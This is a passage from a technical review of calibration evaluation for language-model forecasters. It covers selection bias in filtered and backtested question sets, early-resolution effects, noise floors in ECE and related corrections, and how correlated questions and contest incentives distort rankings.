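The most direct test would be to score a model on random samples of both the attempts that the exam rejected and those that passed, with rejected attempts weighted at 57,000 out of 70,000, their share of the original pool. If the model is calibrated on this mix but overconfident on the questions that passed, the filter created the error. If it is overconfident on the mix too, the filter cannot be the only cause. The evaluator could also calculate *k* at each level of confidence by counting how many of the model's right answers, and how many of its wrong ones, were to questions that had passed.

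The benchmarks discussed earlier cannot replace this test. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b both had larger errors on a filtered set than on another benchmark, but in each case the filtered set was also harder for the model. Griffin and Tversky raised the same objection about the German cities.

Evaluators could answer that objection for models as Juslin and colleagues did for people, by comparing filtered and unfiltered question sets on which a model has the same accuracy. For people, a difference of 5 points remained. It could be larger for models, because the researchers who wrote the general-knowledge quizzes relied only on their own sense of what makes a good question, while benchmark makers can test every question before accepting it.

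The unfiltered set also needs a defined source. The rejected attempts represent only what contributors to the exam tried. Gigerenzer and colleagues were able to define their class as all West German cities above a certain size and draw from it without looking at anyone's answers. An evaluator could do the same with the entries in a reference work, or with the factual questions that users sent to a chatbot in a given week. The result would apply to that class, with its natural share of tricky questions.

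Benchmark makers who want only difficult questions could select them by a model's confidence instead of its failures. They could discard the questions the model answers with more than 90% confidence, for example, and keep all the others, whether its answers were right or wrong. This would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, though it could still distort the results of models whose confidence the makers had not used. But the set would contain none of that model's most confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead a user. To measure how common those errors are, an evaluator also has to draw questions at random from the ones the model was sure about, including those it got right.

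## Questions picked after their outcomes are known

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, record its probabilities and wait. This is often too slow for language models. A question about inflation a year from now takes a year to score, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know. The model shouldn't know these outcomes, because they came after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

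A backtest can give results within a day, but the researchers choose its questions after learning the outcomes. They can use only questions that already have an answer, and they often write them from later news reports. A question's outcome then affects its chance of being included, although nobody intended it to, as with the failure filters in the previous section.

### Questions that resolve early

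Many backtests keep every question that has resolved. This distorts the results for questions of the form "Will X happen by date D?" Such a question resolves Yes as soon as X happens but can't resolve No until the deadline, so before the deadline it can enter the set only as a Yes.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of 200 such questions. For 100 of them the deadline has passed, and 30 resolved Yes. The other 100 are halfway to their deadlines. If the events are equally likely to happen at any time, about 15 of these have already happened and resolved Yes. An evaluator who keeps every resolved question therefore has 115 questions, and 45 of them (39%) are Yes. The forecaster's 30% looks 9 points too low. Its Brier score is 0.247 instead of 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.238 that a constant forecast of 39% would get.

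In general, let *r* be the number of open questions per closed one, multiplied by the share of their eventual Yes outcomes that have already happened. Events given a probability *p* then appear to happen with frequency

$$\frac{p(1+r)}{1+rp}.$$

This is the failure filter in reverse. It multiplies the odds of Yes by 1 + *r*, which is 1.5 in the example. The table repeats the example for other probabilities.

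| Stated probability | Share Yes among resolved questions | Brier score, closed questions only | Brier score, all resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 0.090 | 0.124 |
| 30% | 39% | 0.210 | 0.247 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.210 | 0.179 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.090 | 0.065 |

Extra Yes outcomes make the forecasts look too low at every level. They worsen the Brier score for forecasts below 50% and improve it for forecasts above 50%. Most events with a deadline are less likely than not, so the score usually gets worse.

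In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecaster's probabilities appeared too low at every scoring date before the last deadline. The bias disappeared once all the deadlines had passed.

Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines later than August 2024, when Lehmann collected the data. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions, 1.7% of the set, raised the observed frequency of Yes at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

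The bias can be much larger when the deadlines are far away. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which gave less than a 10% chance of a major earthquake in the area around Ridgecrest. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. If someone scores the forecasts now using only the areas that have had major earthquakes, the forecasts will look too low, because those for the quiet areas can't be scored until 2038.

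Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias. "Will the prime minister stay in office until December?" can resolve early only as No, so a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too high. These questions are less common. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, sorted 2,005 Metaculus questions by hand and found 798 that could resolve early only as Yes and 197 only as No. Another 775 had a fixed date, and the rest were unclear or could resolve early either way.

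Early resolution can also hide a real error. After removing questions whose deadlines had not passed, Hoga and Lehmann found that people's forecasts on the 798 questions were too high. Events that people gave a 25% chance happened 17.1% of the time, compared with 23.2% for events with a fixed date. The difference remained when they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's forecasts on the two kinds of question. An evaluator who kept the removed questions would raise the observed frequencies and might conclude that these forecasters were well calibrated.

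Hoga and Lehmann blame impatience. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves, so an early Yes pays sooner than a No. Suppose an event has a probability *q*, including a probability *e* of happening early, and the forecaster values an early reward 1 + *r* times as much as a late one. The forecaster then does best by stating

$$\frac{q+er}{1+er}.$$

This explains the direction of the error, but forecasters would have to be very impatient to produce an error this large. Even if every Yes came early, they would have to value the early reward at least 1.6 times as much as the late one to forecast 25% when they believed 17.1%. People may also overestimate how soon things will change.

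### Models that know they are in a backtest

A model that knows it is in a backtest can do better than one that treats every question as open, because it can infer some answers from the fact that they are already known. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 asking you whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be Yes, because the visitor could not know that it was No until 2040. The same reasoning can also reveal a No. If a backtest in 2025 includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

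In the example with 115 resolved questions, a model that identifies the 15 with future deadlines can give them all 100%. Its Brier score then falls to 0.183, better than the 0.21 that reflects its forecasting skill, and it looks perfectly calibrated. The same questions made the forecaster that didn't identify them look worse than it was. A backtest that includes questions that resolved early can therefore rank two equally good models differently because only one of them took into account how the researchers chose the questions.

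Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two published sets. The first, from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of them were questions that had resolved early, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The share was at least 10% in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues with questions that resolved by August 2024.

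These shares are large enough to matter. If all the early resolvers resolved Yes, a calibrated forecaster that gave every question 30% would look about 3 points too low on a set with 3.8% early resolvers and 7 points too low on a set with 10%. Its Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.221 on the first set and 0.238 on the second.

Search tools can also spoil a backtest by returning pages written after the supposed forecast date. This is a fault of the search rather than of the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), however, reports that such pages made little difference to its system's results on ForecastBench.

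### Questions written from later news

Forecasting platforms supply too few good questions for many purposes, so some researchers have a language model write them from news articles. The model might read an article from November and write a question that someone could have asked in October, along with its answer. This can produce thousands of questions on many subjects, but they are about things that someone later thought worth reporting, such as schools in Nevada closing for a week. They miss what news outlets don't report, such as schools in Washington staying open.

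Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used this method for Daily Oracle, a benchmark that adds questions every day. They acknowledge that it can miss events that never happened and so never appeared in the news. Paleka and colleagues found that the questions could also be far too specific. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked before it happened. They estimate that over 90% of the questions are like this, though they call the judgment subjective.

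A sensible forecaster would give the Detroit question a probability close to zero. The answer is Yes, so a forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.96, where 1 is the worst possible. Such questions make calibrated forecasts look much too low and make their Brier scores much too high. A model that can infer where the questions come from can get an excellent score by assigning a high probability to anything oddly detailed.

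Dai and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model write two yes-or-no questions per article, the first with the answer Yes and the second with the answer No. This balances the answers but doesn't make the probabilities right. If a forecaster gives 2% both to the body on Omira Street and to a matching event that did not happen, half of the events it gave 2% happened. Its Brier score on the pair is 0.48, while a forecaster who gives 50% to both scores 0.25.

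Balancing also causes a milder problem on ordinary questions. When Dai and colleagues compared their benchmark with a filtered set of questions from forecasting platforms, 64% of the platform questions had the answer No. They discarded enough of the No questions to make the two answers equally common. On the balanced set, events that a calibrated forecaster had given a 30% chance would happen about 44% of the time. Dai and colleagues measured only accuracy, and balancing helps there because it stops a model from scoring well by always answering No. Evaluators measuring calibration should keep the original base rate.

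The matched questions may also differ in wording, because the writer knows which answer each one needs. To test for such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones. It had no access to news or to the later questions' outcomes. The paper's main text reports accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, and an appendix reports up to 80% on four-option questions, where random guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform, the same method was only 55% and 59% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

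Dai and colleagues tested much larger models without access to news, and at the end of the test period these averaged about 51% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions and 52% on the four-option ones. A small, older model is very unlikely to be so much better at forecasting. It had probably learned how the question writer phrases true and false events. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the four-option set with a newer writer and better prompts, the small model's accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

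### Companies and people that disappear

Conversely, question sets can underrepresent events that remove their subject from the news. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would be zero. But journalists write less about the company after the shutdown, so a model that generates questions from later articles is unlikely to ask about its revenue. People who leave public life can drop out of a question set in the same way.

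Suppose 100 companies each have a 10% chance of closing within a year, and 10 of them do. Questions written from later news cover all 90 survivors but only 2 of the closed companies. A forecaster that gave every company a 10% chance of closing now appears to overestimate the risk by almost 8 percentage points, because only 2.2% of the companies in the set closed. But its Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.027, because the set leaves out most of the closed companies, where its forecasts had the largest errors.

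The ranking of forecasters can change too. Someone who always gives a 0% chance of closure would score 0.10 on all 100 companies, worse than the calibrated forecaster. On the 92 in the set, the same person scores 0.022, better than the calibrated forecaster. Researchers who use such a set to train or select models would favor models that ignore the risk of closure.

### Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed

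To correct for early resolution, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the scoring date. For "Will X happen by date D?", D must have passed, even if X has already happened. In the earlier example, the evaluator discards the 15 questions that resolved Yes early along with the 85 that are still open, and the remaining 100 give the correct frequency of 30%.

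This filtering removes only 35 of 2,018 questions on Metaculus, but it removes many more when the questions of interest have distant deadlines. A backtest can use only the period between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present, and Paleka and colleagues show that this period has been shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. A properly filtered backtest of a recent model may therefore cover only forecasts a few months ahead, and good calibration on those may not extend to longer-range forecasts.

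Filtering questions by deadline does not correct the bias in questions written from later news. Even if every question's deadline has passed, the set can still consist mostly of events that happened.

### Better questions from old news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to clean up questions written after the event. The researchers generated short-answer questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. For their training set, they started with about 248,000 articles and 745,000 candidate questions. A second model rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. Of the questions it selected, over 40% contained the answer, although the instructions had forbidden this. After rewriting and further filtering, 7% of the candidates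 remained.

They filtered their test set, which covers May to August 2025, more strictly. They had a model with a search tool check whether each of 1,000 questions was answerable and when the event had happened. News outlets sometimes report events late, and for about 30% of the questions the date was off by more than a month. A late date makes a question too easy, because a model may already have read the answer. After these checks and a manual review, 302 questions remained.

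Asking for a name avoids the choice between Yes and No, but the wording can still reveal part of the outcome. A forecaster asked who will be confirmed by July 17 can infer that somebody will be. In June, a careful forecaster might have put a sizable probability on the vote being delayed. The test therefore measures confidence in the name, given that someone is confirmed by the deadline, which is easier than forecasting both the name and whether the confirmation happens in time.

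Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news skews their questions, and argue that late reporting should not affect comparisons between models. That is reasonable if the models have similar knowledge cutoffs, but a model trained on more recent text would recognize more of the events that the news reported late.

### Writing questions before the events

If someone writes the questions before the events, the outcomes cannot influence which questions get asked. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, also used language models to write questions, mostly starting from news articles. But their system wrote them in late September and early October 2025, about events to be settled between October 15 and December 31. It generated 14,073 questions. Other models discarded duplicates and questions that were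 vague, trivial or hard to verify, leaving 1,499, which the researchers resolved in January 2026.

Only 29% of the questions resolved Yes, close to the rate on Metaculus. News articles often announce plans, and Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out its plan within three months almost always resolved No. A question writer working from the news in January would have seen mainly the plans that succeeded.

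Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 of the questions by hand. Three had no valid answer, which suggests a rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% for questions on Metaculus. Other experts rated 149 questions, accepting about 75% and calling 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The system still produces some bad questions, but whether a question is bad should have little to do with its outcome.

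The models' results differ considerably from those on questions written after the event. Brier scores ranged from 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 at 0.149. Always stating the base rate would score about 0.207, which gives skill scores of 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.28 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for Gemini 3 Pro. All five models tested gave mean probabilities of Yes between 37% and 42%, which is 8 to 13 points above the share of questions that resolved Yes. The same forecasts could have looked too low on questions written from news reports.

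The models' error resembles the one Hoga and Lehmann found in people. Models gain nothing from an early reward, so impatience cannot be the direct cause of their error, although they may have learned it from human forecasts. This is another reason to doubt that impatience explains all of the human error.

The test had some features of a backtest. Between October 21 and 27, the system searched the web for evidence. Some questions could already have resolved by then, so it may have found a few answers. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to take part in the search and made its forecasts from evidence that GPT-5 had saved. Both problems could have improved the models' scores, though they didn't affect which questions were in the set.

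### Live tests

In a live test, the model also has to give its forecasts before the events. This rules out most of the problems in this section, including answers leaked by search tools or by a knowledge cutoff later than the developer stated. The World Cup test and the Metaculus tournament described earlier were both live tests. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes, so a backtest with questions written before the events is a useful compromise. They can run new models on the same questions and saved evidence.

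But early resolution can still distort a live test if someone scores it too soon. Many of the questions Bosse and colleagues used asked whether something would happen by December 31. If they had scored their models in mid-November, almost all of these questions that had already resolved would have resolved Yes. The models' excess of Yes forecasts would have been hard to see, and the model that predicted the most events might have led. Organizers who publish running scores need to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already been answered.

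For questions with distant deadlines, Lehmann suggests asking for probabilities over time. The Geological Survey could have published the chance of an earthquake in each year instead of a single chance by 2038. An evaluator could then already score the forecasts for 2008 to 2025, including those for years without an earthquake. Someone testing a language model could ask for the probabilities that a bill becomes law by the end of March, of June and of December, and score the first answer when March ends, whether or not the bill has passed.

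## How many questions a calibration estimate needs

Drawing questions at random from the target population avoids the selection effects described so far, but a small random sample can still give a misleading estimate. A calibrated model that states 80% confidence on 30 questions should get 24 right on average, yet it gets exactly 24 less than one time in five. ECE is computed from the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so 22 right answers and 26 right answers count equally as miscalibration. Chance can therefore only push a calibrated model's ECE above zero.

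### Why a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE

Suppose a calibrated model gives *n* answers in a bin with confidence *p*. The share of right answers varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{acc}-p|\approx0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

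With *N* questions in *M* equally filled bins, each bin holds *n* = *N*/*M* questions. For ten bins and confidence near 80%, the expected ECE is about 0.06 with 300 questions and 0.02 with 3,000. This expected value is the noise floor, although a model can score below it by chance. The floor is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*, so an evaluator would need about 10,000 questions to reach 0.01.

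Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE does not give the real error, because the floor's effect depends on how large that error is. The table assumes that accuracy is near 80% in all ten bins and that confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount in each.

| Real gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 300 questions | Expected ECE, 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
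| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.100 |

With 300 questions, a perfectly calibrated model and one that is 2 points overconfident have almost the same expected ECE. Chance has little effect on the expected measurement of a true 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, because it rarely reverses the gap's sign.

Overconfidence does not have this bias, because it keeps the sign of each error, so lucky and unlucky answers cancel out. With 300 questions at 80% accuracy, its standard error is about 2.3 points, and about 1,500 questions are enough for a 95% margin of error of 2 points. Checking a particular confidence level takes more data than these figures suggest. An evaluator needs about 200 answers given with 95% confidence to measure accuracy at that level alone to within 3 points.

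### The floor in two published benchmarks

On KalshiBench's 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120. Nel reports that each of the ten bins held between 16 and 42 forecasts. A calibrated forecaster making the same forecasts would average an ECE of 0.058 and would exceed 0.082 only about one time in 20. Claude's forecasts were therefore miscalibrated, but an ECE of 0.120 does not mean that they were off by 12 points on average.

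The floor also depends on which parts of the confidence scale a model uses. GPT-5.2 put all but one of its confidence figures above 50%, and a third of them above 90%, which lowers its floor to 0.038. This makes no practical difference for GPT-5.2 because its ECE is 0.395. But when two models are both well calibrated, the one that uses fewer confidence levels tends to get a lower ECE.

ConfidenceBench has only 200 questions. The Brier score gives an upper limit on the noise there, because the variance of the errors within the bins cannot exceed the mean squared error:

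$$\text{noise floor}\le0.8\sqrt{\frac{M\times\mathrm{BS}}{N}}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103. If its confidence figures ran from 25% to 100%, they filled at most eight of the ten bins, so its floor was at most 0.051. The same calculation gives at most 0.055 for GPT-5. The measured ECEs were 0.069 for Claude and 0.067 for GPT-5, but a calibrated model's ECE would vary by about 0.014 from one set of 200 questions to another, so neither result is clearly above what a calibrated model could get. The underconfidence that ffrench-Constant and colleagues found in all four of Claude's categories is better evidence of a real error, because we would not expect chance to push all four in the same direction.

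### What the error bars measure

Nel reports no error bars for the main results, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran every model three times and report the standard deviation across runs. Since all three runs used the same 200 questions, this standard deviation shows how much a model's answers vary when the questions are repeated, but not how much the result would change with 200 different questions.

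Let σ<sub>b</sub>² be the variance of the average penalty between questions, and σ<sub>w</sub>² the variance between repeated answers to the same question. With *R* runs on *N* questions, the variance of the mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}.$$

Repeating the test reduces only the second term. A model that always gives the same answer with the same confidence would have error bars of zero, even on a 20-question benchmark.

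A volunteer who answered the same questions had a Brier score of 0.105, slightly worse than the 0.103 of the two best models, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed this baseline. With 200 questions, a difference of 0.002 would be at least twice its standard error only if the per-question difference between the person's penalty and a model's had a standard deviation of 0.014 or less. Penalties range from 0 to 1, so the actual standard deviation is almost certainly much larger. The scores are therefore consistent with either the person or the models being better.

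Results for single categories are even less certain, because each has only 50 questions. Random guessing on 50 four-option questions gives an average accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of 6 points. The volunteer's 28% on the unknowable questions is therefore consistent with guessing. A model would need to score about 38% for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Running the questions three times does little to reduce this uncertainty if the model tends to repeat its guesses.

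### The number and placement of bins

For a fixed number of questions, the noise floor grows with the square root of the number of bins. Using fewer bins lowers the floor but lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Merging neighboring bins in Claude's KalshiBench results shows both effects.

| Number of bins | Claude's ECE | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.041 |
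| 2 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.019 |

The forecasts and outcomes are the same in every row, yet ECE is three times as high with ten bins as with one. Going from ten bins to five lowers ECE and the floor by the same amount, so most of that drop is probably noise. With one bin, most of the real error disappears too, because Claude's forecasts were too low near 0% and too high near 100%, and these opposite errors cancel when a single bin averages them.

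Where the bin edges fall can matter as much as the number of bins, especially for models that state confidence in multiples of five. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidence levels. It gets 95% right at 85% confidence, 80% right at 90%, and 95% right at 95%. If the evaluator groups the 90% answers with the 95% answers, ECE is 0.067. If the evaluator groups them with the 85% answers, the errors cancel and ECE is zero. Two evaluators who both put a bin edge at 90% could get these different results because one used "less than" and the other used "less than or equal to".

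Some evaluators choose bin edges that put the same number of answers in each bin, which prevents a few answers from forming a very noisy bin. It also divides the top of the scale more finely when a model gives most of its answers with over 90% confidence. But the edges then depend on the model, so two models on the same benchmark get different bins. The evaluator also still has to decide how to bin tied answers, such as a hundred that all have exactly 95% confidence.

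### Correcting for sampling error

Weather forecasters dealt with these problems before evaluators of language models did. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (2007), Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed consistency bars, which show how far each point of a reliability diagram could fall from the diagonal by chance. The evaluator resamples the forecaster's forecasts with replacement and randomly draws an outcome for each, using the stated probability as the chance of Yes, so the simulated forecaster is calibrated by construction. The evaluator then calculates the observed frequency in each bin, repeats the process many times, and draws a bar from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each bin's frequencies.

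In a simpler version, which keeps the forecasts fixed, four of Claude's ten KalshiBench points fall outside their bars. A calibrated forecaster would average about one. When Claude gave probabilities above 90%, for example, 14 of 20 events happened, while the bar runs from 17 to 20. The overconfidence there is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 48% to 85%, so the gap between it and Claude's average forecast could be from about 9 to 46 points. Calculating ECE in each simulation gives the noise floor for any set of forecasts and any choice of bins.

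Bröcker (2012) and, separately, Ferro and Fricker (2012) examined the same bias in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Bröcker showed that the usual calculation is too optimistic about how much recalibration could improve a forecaster's score. Part of the measured miscalibration is luck, and a correction fitted to luck will not help with new questions. Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones, because chance adds a known amount to them on average. If events in group *k* have a true frequency of π<sub>k</sub>, the expected squared gap is

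$$\mathbb{E}(p_k-o_k)^2=(p_k-\pi_k)^2+\frac{\pi_k(1-\pi_k)}{n_k}.$$

Ferro and Fricker estimate the last term from the data and subtract it:

$$\text{miscalibration}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left[(p_k-o_k)^2-\frac{o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

They subtract the same total from discrimination, because chance also makes the group frequencies look more different than they are. Adding a small adjustment of *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1) to both discrimination and outcome uncertainty removes the remaining bias and keeps the sum equal to the Brier score.

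For Claude on KalshiBench, the correction lowers miscalibration from 0.020 to 0.012, or from a typical error of 14 points to 11. It also lowers discrimination from 0.034 to 0.027. The corrected miscalibration can be negative when a forecaster is well calibrated. Evaluators should keep negative values when averaging over several models or sets, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. The correction requires at least two forecasts in each group.

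ECE uses absolute gaps, so its bias is harder to remove. Kumar, Liang and Ma's *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes a simulation that estimates the bias. It treats the observed accuracy in each bin as the truth, adds simulated sampling error, and calculates how much ECE rises on average. The evaluator then subtracts that rise from the measured ECE. For a calibrated model, this removes only about 40% of the noise floor, because the observed accuracies already contain sampling error. With 300 questions and ten bins, the expected ECE would fall from 0.058 to about 0.034.

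Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, replaces the average error in each bin with a weighted average around every point on the confidence scale, where nearby confidence levels count most. The width of the averaging is chosen from the data so that it equals the resulting error. ffrench-Constant and colleagues include smoothed reliability diagrams in an appendix because smoothing avoids bins. Smoothing removes the problem of bin edges but not the noise. For a calibrated model with 300 answers spread evenly between 50% and 100% confidence, a normal approximation gives an expected smoothed ECE of about 0.036, compared with 0.057 for ten equally filled bins. The smoothed figure falls more slowly as questions are added, and the two are about equal at 3,000 questions.

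In *Stable Reliability Diagrams for Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) use the outcomes to determine the bins. They assume that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower forecasts. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, then merge neighboring groups whenever the later group has a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall. Two evaluators with the same data will always get the same diagram.

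The method, applied here to Claude's ten KalshiBench bins rather than to the individual forecasts, merges three pairs of bins and leaves roughly three levels. About 19% of events happened when Claude gave them a probability below 20%, about a third when it gave between 20% and 60%, and between 64% and 70% when it gave more. Events that Claude forecast at 25% and at 55% therefore happened nearly equally often on this set. The three levels are much harder to see in the original bins, where the frequency drops from 72% to 54% between two neighboring points near the top. But merging uses the outcomes, so the resulting miscalibration estimate is never negative and still tends to be too high in small samples. Dimitriadis and colleagues add simulation-based bands to show how large that effect could be.

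### Testing the estimates against known probabilities

Usually nobody knows a question's true probability, so nobody can directly check how wrong a calibration estimate is. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the Daily Oracle team) solved this in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing three small worlds and writing their rules. In one, a committee accepts or rejects scientific papers. Each paper has eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity, each at one of three levels. The committee accepts a paper if it has no serious validity flaw and a weighted sum of its qualities, plus a random adjustment, reaches a threshold. The other two worlds concern companies defaulting on their debts and an AI system hiding a secret letter in a file name.

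The model reads a short memo that leaves out some information about a paper. Many different papers could have produced the same memo, so the true probability of acceptance is the share of those papers that the committee accepts, weighted by how common they are. For the memo on one theoretical paper with sound arguments and a modest new method, this probability is 86%.

Dai and colleagues used two of the worlds to test estimates of multicalibration error. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its probabilities are right within every group on a list, such as theoretical papers or companies in a recession, as well as overall. They divided the probability scale into ten bins of equal width and calculated

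$$\max_{G,j}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in G\cap B_j}(y_i-q_i)\right|,$$

where *G* is a group, *B<sub>j</sub>* is a bin, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast for memo *i*. There were 53 groups in the peer-review world and 45 in the credit world, plus all the memos together.

They then tested the measure on a forecaster that stated the true probabilities. Its real multicalibration error is zero, but the estimated error, averaged over ten fresh samples of each size, was positive in both worlds at every sample size tested. The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew. A forecaster that always gave the base rate scored much worse than a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 examples, so the measure could still detect large errors.

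Noise affects this measure more than ECE because the measure is the largest of several hundred gaps instead of an average. A single random gap is on average 0.8 standard errors from zero, but the largest of 100 independent gaps is on average about 2.7 standard errors away. An evaluator who calculates calibration separately for many subjects or groups of users and reports only the worst result will find apparent miscalibration even in a perfectly calibrated model.

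Researchers who know the true probabilities can also score a forecaster without using outcomes. Dai and colleagues measured how much worse, on average, each of 16 models' logarithmic scores would be if it gave its own probabilities instead of the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did best in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two worlds. LifeEval used life tables to remove chance outcomes in the same way. In another test, an AI agent worked out the file-name rule from 50 examples and wrote a program that made the best possible decision on all 500 test memos. The program's expected accuracy was 98.1%, but it matched only 97.8% of the actual outcomes because unlikely outcomes happened slightly more often than expected.

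### When questions are not independent

The formulas so far assume that the outcome of one question provides no information about another. This is often false for forecasting questions. If a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, forecasts about mortgages, bond prices and the exchange rate may all be wrong.

Suppose *n* questions come in clusters of *m*, and the errors (outcome minus forecast) of any two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large as for independent questions. The effective sample size is therefore

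$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 500 questions in clusters of ten with ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so they give as much information about average overconfidence as 135 independent questions. An evaluator who wants more precision needs more events, because writing more questions about the same 50 hardly helps. With 100 questions per event, the set would have 5,000 questions but an effective size of only 163, and no number of additional questions about those events could raise the effective size above 167.

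The effect of correlation on ECE depends on how the forecasts are spread across bins. If all ten questions in each cluster fall into the same bin, the noise floor rises by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 0.045 to 0.087 for 500 questions in ten bins with confidence near 80%. If they fall into different bins, the floor stays the same, but ECE varies more from one set of events to the next because chance errors are correlated across bins.

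KalshiBench's cap of two questions per recurring series limits this problem. With clusters of two and the same ρ of 0.3, its 300 questions would be worth about 231 independent ones. But all of them closed within 46 days and 55 concern politics, so questions from different series may still depend on the same events. An evaluator can account for this in the error bars by resampling whole events instead of single questions. Metaculus weights some related questions in its bot tournaments for the same purpose. When it removed the weights from its spring 2026 results, the top ten bots stayed the same, and only the eighth and tenth changed places.

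### How one election can decide a ranking

In an extreme case, most of the answers in a question set depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics for 2025, including whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A careful forecaster estimates the probability of each event under either winner and averages the two. But a forecaster has a better chance of ranking first if it picks a winner and answers as if that candidate had already won.

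Suppose there are 100 such questions and the election is a toss-up. Each event has an 80% chance of happening if one party wins and 20% if the other does. The careful forecaster says 50% every time, while the gambler assumes the first party will win and says 80%.

| | Careful forecaster | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score if the first party wins | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Expected Brier score if the second party wins | 0.25 | 0.52 |
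| Average | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The gambler is much worse on average but wins half the time. If two gamblers enter and back different parties, one of them will almost certainly beat the careful forecaster, whichever party wins. That gambler will also appear well calibrated, because about 80% of the events it gave an 80% chance happened, while the careful forecaster will appear to be off by 30 points. The errors on these questions have a correlation of 0.36, so by the formula above, the 100 questions provide less information than three independent ones. The same would be true of 10,000 questions about the same election.

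The Brier score is still proper here, but a contest rewards whoever comes first. The winner of a 2022 contest said they had chosen their answers to maximize their chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models gamble like this, but point out that a benchmark could select for it anyway. If many models with different biases take part, the top model is probably one whose bias happened to match events, so its score overstates its ability.

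They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that any one election is still uncertain in only one of them. They also suggest reporting both the average of a forecaster's results and how much they vary, as investors do with returns. Neither remedy helps much with very large events such as a pandemic, which could affect almost every question about the following two years.

### The hundred cardinals again

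The conclave example from the first section is also a test with only one event. The uninformative forecaster, who gave every cardinal 1%, had the better ECE, while the informative one, who gave 10% to each of five front-runners, had the better Brier score.

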